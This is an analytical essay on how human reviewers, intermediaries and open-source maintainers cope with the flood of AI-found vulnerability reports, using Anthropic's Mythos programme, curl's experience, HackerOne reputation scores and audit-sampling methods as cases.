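Anthropic's programme shows how quickly such a producer can generate more findings than its reviewers can check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives the counts for 22 May. Garrity and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) give those for late August.

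| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November | Average change per day, May to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 | +27 |
| Not yet reviewed | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 | +64 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | | 5,087 | +21 |
| Known patches | 97 | 421 | 629 | +3 |

At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need more than three years to get through the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, even if Claude never found another flaw. Just to stop the backlog growing, they would have to work more than three times as fast.

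Until 26 August the firms kept up, reviewing about 32 candidates a day while 33 new ones arrived. Over the next ten weeks, new candidates rose to about 174 a day and reviews fell to about 20. Most of the increase seems to have come in October, because Anthropic still put the total at just over 29,000 early that month.

Some of this growth may come from a change in counting. In May, Anthropic attributed all 23,019 candidates to one model, Mythos Preview, while its November total includes candidates from other Claude models. The number of reports is also hard to compare because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. Maintainers therefore received more than 21 reports a day.

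If each review took four hours and each reviewer spent 30 hours a week on reviews, keeping up with the firms' average pace would take about 25 people. Keeping up with 91 candidates a day would take 85 people working at full capacity, or 106 working at 80%. The four-hour figure is a guess. If a review took one hour, each of these numbers would fall by three quarters. But no firm could have hired enough people in October to match that month's increase.

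Hiring reviewers would not have been enough. By May, the firms had confirmed 1,726 findings as valid, and Anthropic had sent 467 reports, not counting those it sent directly without vetting. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 and Anthropic had reported 1,862 after review. The gap between confirmed and reported findings grew from about 1,260 to about 4,150. Some of the findings in that gap will be duplicates or flaws that projects had already fixed, but between May and November the firms confirmed about 26 findings a day while Anthropic reported fewer than nine a day after review.

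These figures suggest that a step after human review was slower than the review itself, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. One likely reason is that Anthropic was holding reports back to avoid overloading maintainers. It says its teams consider how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact.

### When the maintainer is the slower stage

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three known patches. If they are already working as fast as they can, extra reviewers will only lengthen their queue, unless those reviewers also write fixes or hold back minor findings.

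The time it takes to patch a flaw does not seem to explain the whole gap between reports and patches. The 1,596 reports counted in May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 of November's patches had fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch. The rate of patching also stayed at about three a day in both halves of the period, although one would expect it to rise as more reports reached the age at which projects usually fix them.

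These figures still overstate the problem. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports unvetted, so some will have been false alarms or duplicates that needed no patch. Anthropic also misses some fixes that projects make quietly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes patching look far worse than it is by counting only 15 new fixes since its September update. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, took that figure from Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's main count rose by 208.

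The maintainers provide more direct evidence. Anthropic reported in May that several had told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

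However, the reports didn't all go to the same overloaded people. Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 projects by May and 680 by November, so the average per project rose only from about six to between seven and eight. Because the limit applies to each project separately, an extra reviewer can still be useful if the findings go to projects that have time for them.

Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security and needs one hour to assess a report and four to fix the flaw it describes. An intermediary with one reviewer finds three real flaws a week in this project's code, half of them minor, and has money to hire one more person.

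| What the intermediary does | Reports sent per week | Maintainer's hours per report | Flaws fixed per week | Maintainer's backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one reviewer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 104 |
| Hires a second reviewer | 6 | 5 | 1 | 260 |
| Hires someone to write fixes | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 26 |
| Hires someone to write fixes and holds back minor flaws | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Almost none |

The second reviewer doesn't make the project safer, because the volunteer still fixes one flaw a week and now has more reports to choose from. Adding someone who writes fixes more than doubles the number of flaws fixed each week, assuming the volunteer can check a patch in an hour. In the last row, the volunteer has two hours a week to spare, so the intermediary can send some of the minor findings it has held back.

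Holding back minor findings is safe only if they really are minor. Help Net Security compared Claude's severity ratings for 27 published flaws with ratings from maintainers and independent scoring. Claude had overrated 13 and underrated one, a flaw in a tool called jq. That is reassuring about the risk of shelving a serious flaw, but Claude had rated only four of the 27 as medium and none as low, so the comparison is weak evidence about the findings an intermediary would hold back. An intermediary should therefore have someone check a few of the findings it plans to shelve.

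### Checking a sample

An intermediary that can't check every candidate can check a random sample to estimate how many are real. Anthropic's 94.2% true positive share doesn't come from a random sample, so no one can use it to work out how many of the unreviewed candidates are real.

A random sample of 300 would settle this with fairly little work. At their average pace, the firms could review it in 11 days, and the result would be accurate to within about six percentage points. A sample of that size would be almost as accurate for a backlog of 300,000 candidates as for one of 30,000.

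Sampling estimates how many errors a batch contains but doesn't remove them. If 10% of the 31,590 candidates are false, a recipient who accepts them all because a sample looked good will get more than 3,000 false alarms. Samples also tend to miss rare, serious errors. If one medical note in 1,000 contains a fatal dose, a sample of 300 has about a one in four chance of including such a note. Sampling may show the clinic that it needs a better AI scribe, but it doesn't make patients whose notes weren't sampled any safer that day.

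Sampling works better for deciding whether to accept a batch. An intermediary could check ten findings from each large batch and return the whole batch if two or more are false. A batch in which half the findings are false would get through only about 1% of the time. The intermediary would also wrongly return about 9% of batches in which only one finding in 20 is false, but the producer would do the extra work.

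### Checking only where models disagree

Another way to save time is to run several AI systems on the same material and have a person check only where they disagree. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) tried this with medical speech in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*. They ran eight speech recognition systems on 50 recordings, just over eight hours in total, and counted how many systems agreed on each word. A biomedical engineer then listened to the recordings and corrected the transcripts, which showed where the real errors were.

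| Words a person would check | Share of all words | Share of errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which five or fewer systems agreed | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| Those on which six or fewer agreed | 28.6% | 93.7% |

Checking just over a quarter of the words would therefore catch nearly all the errors. Only about one in five flagged words was wrong, but checking them is still a much better use of a reviewer's time than checking words at random, since about one in 16 words overall was wrong.

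Scribes would save less time than the table suggests, because they have to hear the surrounding words to check a flagged one. If the flagged words were spread evenly, about 97% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one. The flagged words probably cluster in difficult passages, but a scribe might still have to replay most of the recording.

The method would also have missed about 310 of the 4,914 errors. In 78 of these, all eight systems agreed on the wrong answer. Karbalaie and colleagues recommend random checks of the text the systems agree on, since nothing else in the method can reveal such errors. A patient's short answers, such as "uh-uh", are an obvious worry, because the method flags nothing if every system drops them.

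These results come from people giving prepared talks, mostly in good recording conditions. The researchers chose these two cut-offs after seeing the results, and relied on one person's corrections. They expect more disagreement in a real clinic, with background noise and people interrupting each other, so a clinic would have to find its own cut-off. The method also checks only the transcript. An AI scribe can start from a perfect transcript and still fail to record in the note that the patient had stopped taking his tablets.

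### Leaving more of the work to machines

Machines can also do some of the checking. Cloudflare and Google automatically run each proposed attack, which removes many false alarms before a person sees them. But a successful attack doesn't show that the flaw is serious. Help Net Security reports that Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. An automatic test can supply that credential, so the attack would succeed and the flaw would still reach a person for review.

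Tests can also leave out defences that protect users. In one Anthropic evaluation, Mythos turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 72.4% of 250 attempts. But the test setup left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do. An intermediary using automated tests should record what each test leaves out, so the reviewer can start there.

Reusable tools save each intermediary from building its own. Anthropic offers qualifying customers the software it uses to scan code and sort findings, along with a tool that drafts threat models. Aniszczyk and colleagues point to free tools for open-source projects, but warn that maintainers need time to learn them and that a badly directed AI agent can quickly use up a small budget. Shared tools may also create shared blind spots. If the producer and the intermediary draft threat models with the same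 tool and it misses a kind of attacker, neither is likely to notice.

The most drastic way to save reviewers' time is to skip their review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes its scanning service as a fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The condition is sensible because a project with a backlog gains nothing from receiving more reports sooner.

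Even so, early results from the service are poor. curl had published 34 of its OSS Scanner reports by November, according to VulnCheck. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Some of the 19 may be ordinary bugs worth fixing. curl is also unusually well examined, so the service's results may be better for other projects.

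Unreviewed reports also seem to contain many duplicates. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that maintainers who had asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. By November, Anthropic counted only 3,225 direct reports. The drop is close to the 1,654 duplicates then listed in its ledger, so perhaps a third of the reports these maintainers received repeated something Anthropic had already found.

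### Where the people would come from

The people best able to judge a report usually have the least time. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, describes receiving 20 to 40 security reports a week. Almost all are AI-written, and usually three to five duplicates arrive as well. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each report takes one to eight hours, so handling them would take 20 to 320 hours a week.

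The maintainer must be working much faster than that, with help from an AI agent that fetches each report. The maintainer disputes the agent's conclusions until it either explains at length why the report is wrong or, more rarely, shows that the flaw is real. The maintainer let through too many false reports in the past and now demands much stronger evidence. This saves time, but the maintainer will probably reject some real flaws, and nobody is counting those.

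Most of this work is explaining that a report falls outside the project's threat model. Someone with less experience could do much of it, given a clear written threat model and a maintainer to ask about doubtful cases. An intermediary could therefore hire more junior staff to sort reports first, and reserve its few experts for judging whether an attack is realistic and for writing fixes. But the experts would have to train the junior staff during the same busy months.

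Security leaders also seem to think that the capacity to fix flaws is scarcer than the capacity to find them. Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software security company, surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July. Asked about the biggest barrier to making the software they depend on more secure, 37% said they detect more flaws than they can fix. Only 11% planned to invest in more detection next.

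### Who should pay

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to help maintainers handle the influx of reports. At $72 an hour, the rate Contrast Security assumed for an engineer, the money would pay about 83 people for a year. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, it would pay for about six weeks of one person's time per project.

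Reviewing 91 candidates a day at four hours each would cost about $9.6 million a year at the same rate. That is more than three quarters of the grants, and it covers only one company's findings and excludes the cost of fixing them. Paying maintainers for four hours' work on each of the 5,087 reports Anthropic has sent would cost about $1.5 million.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI developers should go beyond grants and give maintainers direct support. The developers create much of the maintainers' work and benefit from advertising how many flaws their models find. They also depend on open-source software. In April 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a developer tool that OpenAI used, which could have let them abuse the certificate that verifies OpenAI's Mac software.

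A company that pays for scanning but not for checking has little reason to discard weak findings. Grants don't change this, because a company's contribution stays the same however many reports it sends. A fee for each report would give it a reason to send fewer, better ones.

The main difficulty with charging AI developers is that many reports don't come from them. Anyone with an AI subscription can send Node.js a report, and charging Anthropic or OpenAI for their own programmes would do nothing about those reports. A levy on all use of their models would raise more money, but it would mostly fall on customers who never look for security flaws. A fee could also discourage a company from reporting a real flaw that attackers might find too. The companies that build products on free software benefit from the fixes, so it would be fair to ask them to contribute.

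A fee seems most reasonable for large scanning programmes, which know how many reports they send and have the resources to check them. They could pay into a fund that an independent body distributes, and get the money back when a maintainer accepts a fix sent with the report. The refund would reward the work that maintainers most need. Individual researchers should be exempt, since even a small fee might stop someone from reporting a serious flaw.

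Free access to AI tools is a weaker form of support. Anthropic gives eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, which may help them sort reports and write fixes. But reports will keep arriving after the six months end, and the subscription doesn't give more time to a volunteer who has only five hours a week. To increase those hours, funders have to pay for people's time for long enough that a maintainer can afford to give up other work.

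Funders shouldn't spend all their money on handling reports. The Atlantic Council points to the Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks, which spread malicious software through maintainers' accounts and the systems that publish their code. A project could fix every flaw an AI system reports and still lose control of its next release if someone steals a maintainer's password.

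## Earning trust and letting others check it

Anyone who pays for or relies on an intermediary needs to know whether its checking is any good, and they can't judge that by its popularity. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), trust is valuable to the people who give it only if it is well placed. Supposedly shrewd professionals, for example, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

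Polls can measure how much people trust doctors or journalists, but trustworthiness is much harder to measure because people who don't deserve trust have to hide the fact. O'Neill advises judging particular claims and promises instead of whole professions, using evidence of someone's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. A maintainer therefore needs to know whether the sender of a bug report reproduced the crash and will still answer questions next month, and doesn't need an opinion on AI bug reports in general.

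O'Neill adds that holding an institution to account is meant both to encourage good work and to give outsiders evidence they can use. Some methods provide little usable evidence. When patients sign consent forms they can't understand, for example, the forms protect the hospital from liability but don't help the patients decide whether to trust the surgeon. An intermediary can likewise publish a great deal of data and leave a busy volunteer no better informed.

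### Whom the intermediary answers to

The science policy scholar David Guston uses the term "boundary organisation" for a body that connects science and politics and answers to both. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of the Health Effects Institute, which funds and reviews research on air pollution. US regulators doubted they could trust the car industry's research, and the science behind their own rules was controversial, so the two sides funded the institute equally, at about $3 million each. They approve appointments to its board, which then works independently. One committee chooses the research, and another publishes a critique alongside each finished study.

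Farm advisers in the United States answer both to the state college that employs them to bring research to local farmers and to an elected local committee, which can recommend that the college fire them.

These arrangements suggest that a recipient should ask who pays the intermediary, who can dismiss it, what it gains from passing on more items, and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

A clinic that employs a human scribe pays the scribe and can dismiss them, and the scribe gains only a little time by approving a bad draft. The patient and the clinician who signs the note bear the consequences of a mistake. A maintainer who receives Anthropic's reports is in a weaker position than the clinic. Anthropic engaged the six firms that check its findings, the maintainer can't dismiss them, and the maintainer loses hours to a false alarm. A panel of maintainers with the power to recommend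 dropping a firm would give recipients something like the farmers' committee.

The firms' incentive to pass on findings depends on their contracts. A firm that earns a fee for each confirmed finding will be tempted to approve doubtful ones. A flat fee for each finding examined tempts the firm to reject valid ones instead, because it has to write a report only if it confirms the flaw. Paying by the hour avoids both problems but rewards slow work.

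Answering to both sides has drawbacks. A National Academy of Sciences review in 1993 found that the Health Effects Institute's research was high in quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. An intermediary with the same weaknesses would be little help to a maintainer facing a 30-day deadline. The institute's budget also stayed roughly flat for two decades, largely because the original agreement didn't provide for increases. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) find that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to cross such a boundary. For a maintainer, that might mean a report that matters to the project, gets the facts right and comes from a fair process. The four questions mostly concern legitimacy.

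### What maintainers wanted in 2024

Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, recorded what maintainers valued before the flood of 2026. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...* (2024), Ayala, Ngo and Garcia ran two surveys, of 51 and 90 maintainers, and interviewed 17. Most had used huntr, a platform that paid people who found flaws in open-source projects.

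The maintainers complained most about pressure to review reports and about reporters who cared mainly about money or CVE entries. Their next biggest complaint was about reports without a working demonstration or test. They most valued being contacted privately and the visibility the process gave their projects. The researchers were surprised that poor communication from reporters was the maintainers' smallest problem. One possible reason is that a clear report with a working demonstration needs little discussion.

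For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024), Ayala, Tung and Garcia surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22. Maintainers most wanted a way to call in security experts and more information about reporters' reputations. Their most common request was for help analysing and triaging reports. They were therefore asking for something like an intermediary two years before the flood of reports.

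The complaint about motives applies only partly to AI companies. OpenAI says it generally won't take part in programmes that pay for bug reports. But a company can still want CVE entries for publicity, and Anthropic's dashboard counts 733 security advisories connected with its findings, though Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. The studies may understate how badly some maintainers felt about reporters, because the first study recruited mainly people who had confirmed a flaw through huntr and so had received at least one useful report.

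### What a track record proves

HackerOne, a platform that many projects use to receive security reports, scores reporters on their past accuracy. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter gains seven points when a project accepts a report, loses five when the project closes it as "not applicable", and loses ten for spam. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines a reporter's Signal as their average points per report, which ranges from -10 to 7. HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports. The average excludes duplicates and reports closed as "informative", a label projects often use for accurate reports that don't describe a security problem.

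These invented reporters show how the score works.

| Reporter | Accepted | Not applicable | Informative | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly irrelevant | 4 | 0 | 40 | 7.0 |
| Promising newcomer | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |

A project can set a minimum Signal. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* recommends 1.0 as a starting point for teams that want fewer reports, describing it as a demonstrable record of success. Yet a reporter can reach 1.0 with half of their counted reports dismissed as not applicable. The score also barely reflects the accurate but time-consuming reports that Stenberg described, so another reporter can have a perfect score after wasting the project's time 40 times.

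Minimum score requirements hurt newcomers most. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that people who don't meet a project's minimum get three trial reports, shared across all such projects. If a project accepts any of these reports, they get all three back. Otherwise, they wait up to 90 days after using the third. Someone whose first three reports describe real bugs with no security impact could therefore be locked out for three months and still have no score.

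Some projects are stricter. The Node.js team received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than it could handle, and then began requiring a Signal of 1.0 (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). At first newcomers could still send a few reports, but since 19 February anyone without a score has had to contact the team through a chat channel. This is reasonable for an exhausted team, but a newcomer who has found a serious flaw may give up.

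A track record is also little help in judging a reporter who changes methods. Someone with ten accepted reports in the past year could start forwarding an AI system's raw output, have ten reports dismissed as not applicable, and still have a Signal of 1.0. A patient attacker can also build a good record on purpose. Ayala and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a file compression tool, where a maintainer deliberately inserted a vulnerability two years after joining the project.

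An intermediary's record is most useful to a project that has dealt with the same people before on the same kind of work. Projects could keep their own tally of each sender's reports, including the accurate but irrelevant ones that HackerOne leaves out.

### What published error rates leave out

A recipient should ask who judged the items behind a published error rate. The firms' 94.2%, for instance, includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. A rate based on maintainers' own judgments would be more useful to other maintainers, even if it were much lower.

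The recipient should also ask whether anyone rechecks the items the intermediary discarded. Recipients see false alarms but not misses, so nearly all their complaints will be about false alarms, and an intermediary that wants to please them will gradually become too strict. The same can happen in legal aid, where a lawyer will complain about a hopeless case, but a tenant the office wrongly turned away may never learn of the mistake.

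Anthropic's firms had rejected 367 findings by November, and the company's dashboard doesn't mention any routine recheck of these. Even if every rejection were wrong, the firms would have missed few flaws compared with the 6,009 they confirmed, so rechecking a sample of the confirmed findings would reveal more about their accuracy. Rechecking rejections matters much more in child protection, where police close large numbers of reports and one mistake may leave a child in danger.

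### Deferring on severity and labelling AI findings

Anthropic promises to generally defer to maintainers on severity, which matters because from January 2027 the severity rating determines the deadline. Anthropic makes an exception when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. By contrast, OpenAI reserves the right to publish when it and a maintainer disagree materially about severity.

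Deferring to the recipient shows respect for its knowledge of its own software, but the recipient can be wrong or have reasons to play down a flaw. Ayala and colleagues cite earlier research in which some organisations asked outside security testers to lower their severity ratings. Anthropic sensibly publishes Claude's rating, the firm's and the maintainer's side by side where they exist. The maintainer has the final say in most cases, but outsiders can still see any disagreement.

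A label saying that AI found a flaw is weaker evidence. It shows some honesty about the report's origin, but it takes no effort to add, and a dishonest sender can leave it off. It is most useful later, when a maintainer can count how many of a sender's labelled reports were right.

### How Anthropic's hash ledger works

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. But if it waits months to publish them, outsiders may wonder whether it has rewritten them in the meantime. Its public ledger addresses this with hashes, short strings of characters that child-protection software also uses to recognise files.

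Suppose Anthropic finds the photo viewer's caption flaw in March. It writes the details in a file, including the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings so far. It then runs the file through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns any file into a string of 128 characters, and publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work out the flaw from the string.

In June, once the disclosure window has closed, Anthropic publishes the file itself. Anyone can download it, run it through the same formula and compare the result with the string from March. If Anthropic had changed a single letter, the strings wouldn't match. For example, it couldn't lower Claude's original rating from critical to medium, to make the model look better at judging severity, without being detected.

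| Stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and, in most cases, the original file |

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. It doesn't show whether the flaw described in the file is real or important, which only people who understand the software can judge.

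The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says this date can be earlier than the date when the company calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore be sure only that the file hasn't changed since the hash appeared in public. In late August, Garrity noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk. Anyone relying on the ledger should save a dated copy after each update.

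Outsiders also can't check the contents of some withdrawn entries. Anthropic never removes a hash, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash, the commitment date and the fact that it was withdrawn. Editing a finding also creates a new hash and marks the old entry as withdrawn, so Anthropic could in theory seal two versions of a finding and reveal the more flattering one. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in August, about 9% of the ledger. There are innocent reasons to withdraw an entry, such as learning that somebody had already reported the flaw.

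The ledger leaves out findings that the firms rejected, so outsiders can't check those verdicts, but it has made some other outside checks possible. In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that the ledger omitted the one numbered flaw Anthropic had publicised at the programme's launch, and that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. The missing flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was on Anthropic's dashboard by November. In August, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421.

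Garrity also questioned the true positive share because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weak, since a duplicate can be a real flaw and a withdrawn entry may only have been edited. The mismatched totals are a fairer criticism. Few maintainers will calculate a hash themselves, so the ledger helps them mainly if someone like Garrity keeps checking it and explains the results in plain language.

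### When the AI company pays the people who check its work

Anthropic describes its six firms as independent, but it engaged them itself, and its dashboard doesn't show how it pays them. A similar arrangement worked badly in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

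The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that 233 of the 473 plants in the sample joined the new system. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most.

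Anthropic's conflict of interest is probably milder than that of a polluting plant, which benefits from every false pass, because Anthropic's false alarms annoy maintainers. But Anthropic does benefit from publicity about how many real flaws its models find, and a high true positive share makes that number more impressive. The firms have contradicted their client on severity by lowering many of Claude's "critical" ratings. This is good evidence that they aren't simply approving whatever Claude produces, though it doesn't show how reliably they judge whether a flaw is real.

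Concern for their reputation may also keep the firms honest. Bond rating agencies face a similar conflict because the companies they rate pay their fees. An agency that protected its clients would tend to downgrade them late, after investors had seen the trouble. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict.

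Later evidence is less reassuring. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (2019), Badoer, Demiroglu and James found that investors demanded higher returns on a bond when the rating paid for by its issuer was more favorable than one paid for by investors. Investors could protect themselves because they had a second opinion from an agency with different interests.

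A security firm's reputation gives it a reason to be careful only if people can see its mistakes. Maintainers will notice some false alarms, but Anthropic publishes one combined true positive share for all six firms, which doesn't show whether any one of them is careless. Publishing separate figures, based partly on maintainers' verdicts, would give each firm a stronger reason to be careful. As in Gujarat, Anthropic could also assign findings to firms at random and pay a different firm to repeat some of the checks. It would be better still if an independent fund paid the firms, because Anthropic could then no longer reward a firm for agreeing with it.

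### A short audit

An intermediary can test its own work by having the recipient judge a sample of items again without knowing the original verdicts. If it passed on 200 items last quarter and stopped 800, someone outside the intermediary would draw a random sample from each group, remove the verdicts and mix the items together. All the items should be in the same format. If the accepted items are polished reports and the rejected ones are raw machine output, the recipient will easily guess the verdicts.

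| Original verdict | Items | Sampled | Judged real by the recipient | Estimated real items in the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 200 | 50 | 42 | 168 |
| Stopped | 800 | 150 | 3 | 16 |

In this invented example, 16% of the items passed on were false alarms. The intermediary also stopped about 16 of an estimated 184 real items, or 9%. This miss rate is very uncertain because it depends on three items. The stopped pile could plausibly contain about three to 46 real items, for a miss rate of 2% to 21%. Combining several quarters' audits would narrow the range, and planted errors can help when real misses are too rare to sample.

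Judging 200 items at half an hour each would take 100 hours, which no volunteer should have to donate. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for an engineer, the work would cost $7,200. A funder could reasonably include that amount in the intermediary's grant and let the recipient choose who does the judging. The recipient can also be wrong, so a third person should review the items on which it and the intermediary disagree.

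The method needs some changes outside software. A clinic would compare samples of both the passages a scribe approved and the scribe's corrections with the recordings. A legal aid office should have an outside lawyer review a few refusals every week rather than once a quarter, because a tenant it wrongly turned away may have only days left to answer the landlord's suit.

The intermediary should publish both error rates, along with the sample sizes, who did the judging and what they counted as real. It should also announce the publication date before the audit starts, so that others will notice if it withholds an embarrassing result.

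## Deciding when to do without an intermediary

An intermediary that someone has to pay, supervise and audit should do better than the alternatives. The curl project is useful for comparing them because it is small, has an estimated 30 billion installations, and changed how it receives reports several times in 2026. Daniel Stenberg describes the changes on his blog, in posts such as *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

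### How curl tried to control the flood

curl had paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne since April 2019. The bounty brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, and for years more than 15% of reports described real ones. In 2025 that share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed poor AI-written reports and suspected that the prospect of money was a big part of the problem. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because other projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

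The curl team ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its security reports to GitHub. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the team nowhere to discuss them without the reporter, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). On 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

The reports that arrived there were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have put off some careless reporters. But maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change, so better AI models probably explain most of it.

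Good reports brought more work, because each real flaw needed a patch and a public advisory. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them.

The pause in July gave the curl team a rest. The team went back to reviewing new features and remembered why it enjoyed the work. One person emailed Stenberg a report during the pause, which he ignored. When the pause ended, Stenberg said he would be surprised if it had helped attackers, but that nobody knew yet. The flood of reports then resumed. curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), compared with nine in September.

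Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. It still takes reports of high- and critical-severity flaws privately. Stenberg describes the rule as part of a survival strategy and says it may not be the last step.

### What curl made of four channels

In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl on the project's behalf (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). A Trail of Bits engineer then spent a week on the code, and Stenberg reported the result in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026. In November, curl received its first batch of reports from Anthropic's automated OSS Scanner (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

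| Channel | What arrived | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports, spring | More than one a day by late May | 15% to 16% | Many ordinary bugs |
| Mythos scan, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 3 documented limitations, 1 ordinary bug |
| Trail of Bits week, June | 22 issues | 1 | Ordinary bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

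These figures don't show which channel is best, partly because the rows cover different things. Mythos and OSS Scanner listed ordinary bugs (about 20 and 23, respectively) separately from their claimed vulnerabilities, while Trail of Bits' 22 issues included every kind of problem. If the separately listed bugs are included, the confirmed share is about 4% for Mythos, 5% for Trail of Bits and 7% for OSS Scanner, which reverses the order of Mythos and OSS Scanner.

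The code was also cleaner by the time of the later searches. Before the Mythos scan, the curl team had fixed 200 to 300 bugs that other AI tools had found in the previous eight to ten months. The models differed too, since Trail of Bits used OpenAI's. By November the curl team had also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of OSS Scanner's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring.

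The table also leaves out OSS Scanner's most important find. Stenberg credits the scanner with the upload flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September, more than three weeks before the service opened to other projects. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, and fixing it probably helped users more than fixing all five of November's flaws. However, Tong's report included a reproducer that Stenberg admired, so the find is weak evidence that people add nothing to the scanner's work.

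### Asking for unchecked reports

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, its service for unreviewed reports, on 8 October. It modelled the service on Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source software. Projects have to apply, and Anthropic looks for established software that many people depend on.

The service makes the most sense for a team like curl's, which can judge a report about its own code better than an outsider can. Of OSS Scanner's 45 claims, 41 described a real problem of some kind, so a reviewer who removed only false alarms would have spared the team four reports.

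But the team also had to do the rest of an intermediary's work. All 45 reports arrived in one email. Stenberg turned them into separate public issues, which took a lot of manual work, and spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. The reports were far too long, and although many came with suggested patches, most of the fixes still took human effort. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about the experience.

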